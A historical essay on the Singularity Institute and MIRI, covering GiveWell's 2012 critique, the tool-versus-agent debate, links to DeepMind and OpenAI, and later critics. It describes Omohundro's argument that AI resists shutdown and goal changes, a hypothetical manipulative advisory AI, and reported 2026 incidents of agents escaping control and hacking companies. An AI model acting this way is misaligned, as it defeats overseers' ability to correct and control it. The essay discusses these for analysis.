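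OpenCog is harder to reconcile with the institute's purpose. It was an open-source project to build a general AI, and it began in 2008 with a grant from the institute and a large body of code from Novamente, a company associated with Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had become the institute's director of research in 2007, and Google paid for eleven interns to work on the project in the summer of 2008. The institute was funding this work six years after Yudkowsky decided that he was not ready to write code. The institute lost interest in OpenCog after Emerson left in early 2009, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010, according to Timelines.

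The Visiting Fellows programme, which began in 2009, brought students and graduates to the Bay Area to write papers and talks. Carl Shulman, who was by then working with the institute, wrote on arms control and intelligence explosions. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote on whether expected utility can be calculated for an idealised AI that considers every computable hypothesis. One person who was there recalled that fellows earned points under an internal scoring system for LessWrong karma and conference papers, but none for improving the organisation.

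The institute's 2011 plan listed six main publications from ten years, three of them Yudkowsky's essays of 2001, 2004 and 2008. The others were de Blanc's paper, a paper on the drives that almost any advanced AI would tend to have, and *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's theory of how to choose when others can predict your choice. This would have been a low output for a university department, but the institute was small and had put much of its effort into the Summit and LessWrong.

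### The theft

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that money was missing. Two former employees had stolen $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007 and more than a fifth of the year's budget of $541,080. The institute hired Labenz as chief compliance officer the next month and sued the two former employees. In 2012 it won judgments that required them to repay everything, but by that July it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

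The LessWrong member knew about the theft and still decided to donate. He thought the institute spent carefully, and he was impressed that the Summit made money. But he could judge only what tax forms record, and he ended by suggesting that somebody ask GiveWell for expert advice.

### GiveWell's review

In June 2010, GiveWell told its readers that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good (GiveWell 2010). Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed GiveWell, then spent two years looking further. He interviewed the staff and debated the institute's work with Tallinn, one of its main donors (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky doubted that anybody could usefully design these so far ahead, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the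 Internet existed.

In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He had at first assumed he disagreed because he didn't understand the subject. After long talks with supporters and reading most of the Sequences, he thought nobody had answered his objections.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built an AI far more capable than any human, with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent once somebody switched the AI on. The programmers might have written down their values wrongly, or written them down correctly without seeing that they would lead to terrible results. The AI might also have a mistaken picture of the world, and the mistake might not show until the AI had changed much of the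 world. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that nobody could test this one before switching the AI on.

The institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed about the difficulty. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, added other ways to fail, such as an AI whose values shift when it revises its ideas about what the world is made of. But he thought that not trying would be worse, since an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, disputed Karnofsky's figure of 90 per cent. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. Given two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses, Yudkowsky said, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome".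 He conceded much of Karnofsky's point by adding the second condition, because the penalty for a wrong guess was what worried Karnofsky. But Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought there was a safer kind of AI that the institute had ignored. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. If the user dislikes the route, the program takes no action. It doesn't want anything, so it has no reason to trick anyone into taking its advice.

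Karnofsky said that tools and agents both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. He thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool, and that people should picture advanced AI the same way by default. A powerful tool could also help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make the institute's theories unnecessary. His proposal differed from Yudkowsky's box games, in which a hostile AI is locked up and questioned, because a tool in his sense would have no goals to frustrate.

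Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program. Google Maps does not check every possible route, and a program that plans cures or inventions could check only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, so it would have to do original research to find good ones. People also could not follow its reasoning. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, no human could confirm unaided that the protein would fold as predicted.

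Even if the programmers then ask for plans that people understand, the program could still manipulate them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports, with 99.999 per cent reliability, that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. The report was accurate, but the program chose it for its effect on the patient. Rewarding the program for good results instead of accurate reports would also reward useful lies. The example is a good reply to the claim that a tool can't manipulate anyone, but only if the tool chooses its words by their effect on the reader. Karnofsky had in mind a tool that prints its calculation in a fixed format.

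Karnofsky argued in the comments that programmers could have an approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, work out a plan, print it and answer questions about it. They could then keep adjusting the program until its plans looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew how to give AIXI a goal about the outside world, because its goals refer only to its own sense data. He added that nobody could read its picture of the world either, because it combines a vast number of programs, each of which might represent things differently. They disagreed mainly about whether people would be able to see what such a machine was thinking. Karnofsky assumed that they would, by analogy with ordinary software, but neither man had a powerful system to examine in 2012.

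Yudkowsky rejected the charge of neglect. He listed well-known thinkers on AI, from I. J. Good to Norvig, who had not come up with tool AI as the obvious answer. He also pointed out that most software acts without waiting for human approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix or a trading program buys shares in microseconds. Muehlhauser added the economic argument that agents are useful, so even if the first six teams are careful enough to build only tools, the seventh may build an agent.

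A system administrator put this more concretely in a comment on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once a program did so reliably, he took what he called the "natural progression" of letting it act with as little human input as possible.

### A long chain of assumptions

Karnofsky's remaining objection to the theory was that too many things had to happen for Friendliness research to matter. AI would have to jump suddenly from specialised programs to a system better than people at everything. If specialised tools improved gradually instead, they might change the world so much that theories from 2012 would be of no use. He doubted that builders could separate intelligence from friendliness even after such a jump, because programmers already judged a system such as Siri by how helpful it was. He thought it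 over 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or close to meaningless.

Muehlhauser replied that the case did not depend on a sudden jump. Machines will eventually do most tasks, he argued, because people can copy and improve them, but the machines will not necessarily do what people want. Research could improve the odds that they do, and it may take decades, so it should start now. He also described a "computing overhang", in which the hardware for advanced AI exists long before the software. Once somebody wrote the software, the world could go from one such AI to ten billion as fast as people could copy it, even without an intelligence explosion.

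This argument is better than the one Karnofsky attacked and needs fewer assumptions, but the institute was not known for it. Muehlhauser admitted the misunderstanding was natural, since the organisation had "Singularity" in its name and Yudkowsky had spent years arguing for a very fast takeoff.

### The organisation's record

Karnofsky was hardest on the institute itself. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post reprinting this part of his review, drew comments from readers who had held similar views for years. He complained that the institute had not argued clearly for its views, although raising awareness was one of its aims. It had few impressive endorsements, and he suspected that even Thiel and Kurzweil disagreed with it. In their Summit talks, Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to rely on openness and strong institutions.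 Karnofsky also objected that core staff spent their time on LessWrong and rationality training when they were supposed to be solving Friendly AI.

Staff also seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no evidence that they were. He enjoyed the Sequences, but said that good essays on basketball do not show that the author can play. He wanted successful businesses, prizes or clear innovations as evidence. Muehlhauser objected that rationality only weakly predicts success, and that inheriting a billion dollars predicts it better. Karnofsky's test is crude, but the institute was selling rationality training and had not offered a better test.

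Muehlhauser conceded much of the rest. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and its endorsements weak, and said it had hardly sought endorsements. He also agreed that staff had overestimated their rationality and that the institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. He did not accept that outreach had been a distraction. He argued that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to find supporters before it could have either.

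Yudkowsky admitted in the comments that he had lacked the ability to run the institute and had known it, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. When Muehlhauser took over, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

Supporters sometimes told Karnofsky that the goal was important enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He called this Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky agreed that the argument fails, and Muehlhauser said the institute didn't think its chance of a large effect was tiny. Karnofsky advised anyone worried about extinction to put the money into a fund for later use, which he thought would help the institute's mission more than a donation to the institute would. Few donors seem to have followed this advice, since donations rose by half in 2012 and by almost a third in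 2013, though they might have risen faster without him.

### The dispute since 2012

Karnofsky became more concerned about AI risk before he came to view the institute more favorably. In 2016 he wrote that he now considered the risks of advanced AI much more important than he used to. That year Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell's work with the foundation Good Ventures, gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its technical research. It gave another $3.75 million in 2017.

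The market moved from tools to agents, as Muehlhauser and the system administrator expected. The leading laboratories first sold chatbots that answered questions, then gave them the means to act, and by 2026 were selling agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Karnofsky was wrong to expect that advanced AI would stay a tool by default, but the popularity of agents doesn't refute his separate claim that tools would be safer. His view was also closer than Yudkowsky's to how the laboratories now work, which is to build, test and correct systems without a finished theory of Friendliness. His forecast that the question of an AI's goals would come to look meaningless has held up badly, because the laboratories now employ people to study it.

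### The overhaul and the new name

The institute began its overhaul before Karnofsky's review. In their August 2011 plan, the staff proposed moving rationality training to a separate organisation so that the institute could concentrate on research. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern that April and became executive director in November, with no management experience. He read what experts recommended, often in a *For Dummies* book on nonprofits, and did it. The institute consolidated its bank accounts, had at least three staff members check them, and began publishing monthly progress reports. On 8 May 2012, three days before the review appeared, it announced that the new training organisation would be called the Center for Applied Rationality.

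Selling the Summit was a bigger reversal, because the 2011 plan had described it as a growing source of funds and suggested taking it abroad, perhaps to Australia. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the event. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute. The tax summaries list asset sales of $332,000 in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013, which may include the Summit, but they do not identify the assets.

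The sale also led to the new name. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013, explaining that it had agreed with Singularity University to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It had looked for a name that better described its work. The change also dropped the word "Singularity", which Muehlhauser had blamed for misunderstandings, though the institute did not give that as its reason.

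In April 2013, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and turn its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had held its first week-long workshop on logic and probability in November 2012, and more followed in 2013. On its tax form, MIRI now gave its purpose as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, but the last item listed under that purpose was still to build such an intelligence "as necessary". Without the Summit, MIRI spent just over half as much in 2013 as in 2012, and it ended the year with $1.78 million, enough for about two and a half years of spending at the 2013 rate.

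## How much of the later AI safety field came out of this community?

The community's clearest contributions to the later field were an introduction to an investor, some early money and a set of ideas that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought to a wide audience. The community contributed much less to the methods that laboratories now use to make AI systems behave as intended, most of which came from machine learning. Many people who work on safety have read LessWrong, but that is weak evidence that their ideas came from it, since they could have got them elsewhere.

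### Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg finished a doctorate on measuring machine intelligence in 2008, and a Canadian sister organisation of the institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his work. That autumn he told Yudkowsky, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that solving Friendliness first would take too long. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate job to finish before or after building the AI, because "Do the right thing" was "not a module". He thought a safe AI needed a particular kind of design, which ruled out most others, so a team that ignored safety was no closer to building one. He also told Legg to ignore rivals and time pressure, because having less time does not make the problem easier.

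Legg thought this made the institute's position worse. It was a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, so someone else would probably finish first and its work would have no effect. Most AI researchers he talked to thought concern about safety was "nuts". If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible because that was the one likely to matter. Another commenter replied that finishing sooner helps only if the builder's plan has some known chance of working, and otherwise just brings the disaster forward.

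In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy who had designed computer games and then studied neuroscience. He found no investors at home for a company whose first product was more than a decade away. According to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Hassabis met Peter Thiel at the 2010 Singularity Summit and talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of his company. Thiel, also a strong chess player, invited him to his house the next day, heard the pitch and invested about $2 million for half the company.

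Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relies on the New York Times, reports that the chess conversation took place at a party in Thiel's home and that the investment was $2.25 million. Yudkowsky's part is less well documented. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a blogger's review of Mallaby's biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel.

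The Summit connection is solid, whichever room the conversation took place in, but its importance is harder to judge. Mallaby says nobody else was "crazy enough" to invest, which suggests DeepMind might not have started without Thiel. But Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year, and someone that determined might well have reached Thiel another way.

Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because he found it too expensive and too mainstream, according to LessWrong's *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, another account of Mallaby's book. Jaan Tallinn's fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent. Google bought the company in early 2014 for about $650 million. Hassabis negotiated for a committee to oversee how Google used the technology and offered Elon Musk a seat on it, but the blogger calls the plan "a complete failure" because no such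 committee now exists. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

Legg's wish to work on safety alongside real systems had a more lasting result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which he wrote in 2017 with five others from OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a way to train a program using human judgements. People watched pairs of short video clips of the program's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program learned from these choices to predict what people would prefer, and the first program was rewarded according to those predictions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, though nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. Laboratories later used versions of this method to train chatbots. Paul Christiano, the lead author, had attended MIRI's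 workshops and written a paper with Yudkowsky, so there is a personal link, but the method comes from machine learning and gives no guarantee of the kind Yudkowsky wanted in 2008.

### Tallinn as a funder

Tallinn's path is the easiest to document. He read Yudkowsky's essays after his success with Skype, wrote to him and met him in 2009, and was matching donations to the institute by the end of 2010. He then funded organisations that Yudkowsky did not run. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and others.

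The Future of Life Institute introduced AI safety to people who had never read LessWrong. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico, and Musk gave it $10 million for research soon afterwards. Its first round of grants went to 37 projects, many of them at universities. MIRI applied alongside many others and received one of the grants. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

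Tallinn has also financed AI laboratories, investing in DeepMind and leading the first large investment in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. His career supports the claims that the community created the safety movement and that it helped to create the AI race.

### Bostrom and the textbook

*Superintelligence* did more than any of the institute's own publications to make its ideas respectable. In the book, Bostrom uses Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" and gives a section to Coherent Extrapolated Volition. One of his examples of a goal going wrong closely resembles Yudkowsky's tiny smiley faces: an AI is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

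Bostrom also put the argument about an intelligence explosion into a simple form. He divides the effort going into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by the system's resistance to improvement, its "recalcitrance":

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

While people do the work, the effort in the top of the fraction grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work, its effort grows with its intelligence, and if recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, growth slows instead. Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about this in 2008. The formula clarifies their disagreement but doesn't settle it, because nobody has measured recalcitrance.

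Bostrom worked independently of the institute, but he and Yudkowsky influenced each other for more than fifteen years, and for some ideas it is no longer possible to say who had them first. Both had been on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1998, two years before the institute existed, and the institute later took much of its vocabulary from his 2002 paper on existential risks. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, he imagined a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips and, citing Yudkowsky, wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be "friendliness". In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had its own funding and staff.

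The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, appeared in December 2009. Its discussion of risk summarises Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, but expect their designs to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns. This was real recognition for a self-taught author, but the summary takes up one paragraph of a very long book. The first edition, in 1995, had already ended by asking what would happen if AI researchers succeeded, so Russell did not need Yudkowsky to raise the subject.

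### Other ways into the subject

The same part of the textbook cites Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave the field one of its central arguments. Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If somebody switches it off, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win, and to resist changes to its goals, which would lead to fewer wins. Nobody has to program these motives in, because they follow from almost any goal that an AI pursues well enough. Omohundro had spoken at the 2007 Summit and knew the institute's people, but he argued from the economics of rational choice, and Bostrom built directly on his paper.

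Other parts of the field owed the community less. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published a method for inferring what someone wants from what they do, and Russell later made this the basis of his approach to safety. In 2013 a team largely from Google found that a neural network could misidentify an image after changes too small for a person to notice, which started a large literature on reliability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began to warn publicly about extinction in 2023, after he saw what language models could do.

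*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) came partly out of this community. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano and three colleagues discussed a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. They treated such accidents as ordinary research problems, and said that people could work on them without accepting extreme scenarios. Several of them knew the rationalists well, but the group worked much as Karnofsky had recommended in 2012, and rather differently from the institute.

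### The critics' family tree

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, group together transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the wish to build general AI grew out of this bundle, and that the bundle has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that engineers can test whether a bridge or a medical program is safe because it has a defined use, but that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They conclude that people should build systems for specific purposes instead.

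The engineering argument is better than the historical one and does not depend on it. The history shows that many of the same people moved through these movements, as the Extropians among the institute's supporters did, but this is not enough to show that one belief caused another. Globaia, in an outline of the bundle that cites Torres, lists Thiel, Tallinn, Yudkowsky and the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin as figures of rationalism, though they have wanted very different things from AI. The sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory by treating people who disagree as a single movement.

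Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, opens his book *More Everything Forever* (2025) with Yudkowsky's hopes for immortality and unlimited wealth. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reviewed the book as an account of old dreams restated in technical terms. Becker thinks superintelligence and the settlement of space are fantasies that let very rich people ignore present problems. His view of AI soon became much less plausible, since by late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. His complaint about who gains from the fantasy does not depend on his view of AI.

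In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accuses the community of "abusive experiments, race science, and an affection for autocracy" and asks why the public should trust its alumni on AI. That is a fair question for people who want to influence policy, but a community's bad conduct is not evidence about whether its arguments are sound.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offer a more useful criticism in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. The forum attracts people, career advisers send them to research groups, and the researchers judge one another's work by shared standards. John Baez had a similar worry in 2011. The institute and LessWrong began this pattern on a small scale with the visiting fellows, though effective altruism's donors later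 paid for most of its growth.

Critics of the field still tend to treat Yudkowsky as the person to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that the AI safety community has no central argument but does have "a central figure". The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in choosing the most extreme opponent. Many safety researchers think disaster is far less likely than Yudkowsky does.

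### Did the warnings speed AI up?

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Yudkowsky had been calling for slower progress for years, so this was partly a taunt. It also suited Altman to credit his most prominent critic with a founding role.

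Much of it is still true. According to Mallaby, Musk met Hassabis through Thiel, who had backed both men, and boasted that a colony on Mars would save humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow. Musk fell silent, then said that he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, but Google bought it. In February 2015, Altman praised *Superintelligence* on his blog. That May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December.

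Legg made this argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky had made it earlier, when he wanted to hurry because something worse might arrive first. Each new laboratory could give the same reason for existing, and each gave the next another rival to worry about. Mallaby says that all the early laboratories began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity.

The best reply is that the technology came from elsewhere. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the rush into neural networks in 2012, came from Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither group depended on Yudkowsky, and large companies would have invested in neural networks anyway because they were useful. The community probably brought forward, by a few years, the date at which well-funded laboratories openly aimed at general AI.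 If so, it made the danger it feared arrive sooner, but it also meant that some people in those laboratories had thought about the danger before they began. Nobody can say with confidence which effect was larger.

### MIRI after 2013

MIRI spent the next few years on mathematics. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who had come to the subject through LessWrong, became its executive director in 2015. MIRI's best-known result, *Logical Induction* (2016), describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. The probabilities count as good enough if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits by betting against them while risking only a limited sum. The paper answers a real question about reasoning, but laboratories do not use the result to train their systems. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most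 of its newer research private, and at the end of 2020 it said that this research had not worked out as it hoped.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and technical research third, because it no longer expected research to succeed in time. This reversed its 2013 priorities. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

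They argue that companies grow an AI through training rather than designing it line by line, so nobody chooses what it ends up wanting. Evolution favored humans who found calories, but their descendants invented sweeteners that have none. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful may come to want something that only resembled helpfulness during training. If it is much more capable than people, it will use the world's resources to get that, and people will die as a side effect. This version of the argument does not require a seed AI that rewrites its own code, which was central to Yudkowsky's case in 2000.

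They propose an international ban on building more powerful AI, with inspectors monitoring any collection of more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. Yudkowsky had once advised supporters to evade regulation, and in 2003 he told Bill Hibbard that nobody could write rules that would make a project safe. A ban avoids that objection because inspectors only have to count chips. Its weakness is that governments must give up something they badly want. Gebru and Torres also want the companies to stop trying to build general AI, but for almost entirely different reasons.

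On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, listed admirers including Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and noted that a congressman had held the book up in Congress. They also pointed to incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and hacked other companies. These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but weaker evidence that the loss will be permanent, because people stopped the agents.

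By then some of the warnings were coming from inside the laboratories. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Duncan thinks many people first heard of the subject from Coxon's resignation letter. A week later, Soares (2026) made MIRI's case in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* on the news site Zeteo, which then published a reply by the technology critic Paris Marx.

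Soares, now MIRI's president, has stopped saving for retirement because he believes AI could cause human extinction within the next decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). Barnett and colleagues object that nothing could prove such predictions wrong. If humanity survives the decade, that would count against Soares's prediction, but only slightly, because he said only that extinction could happen by then.
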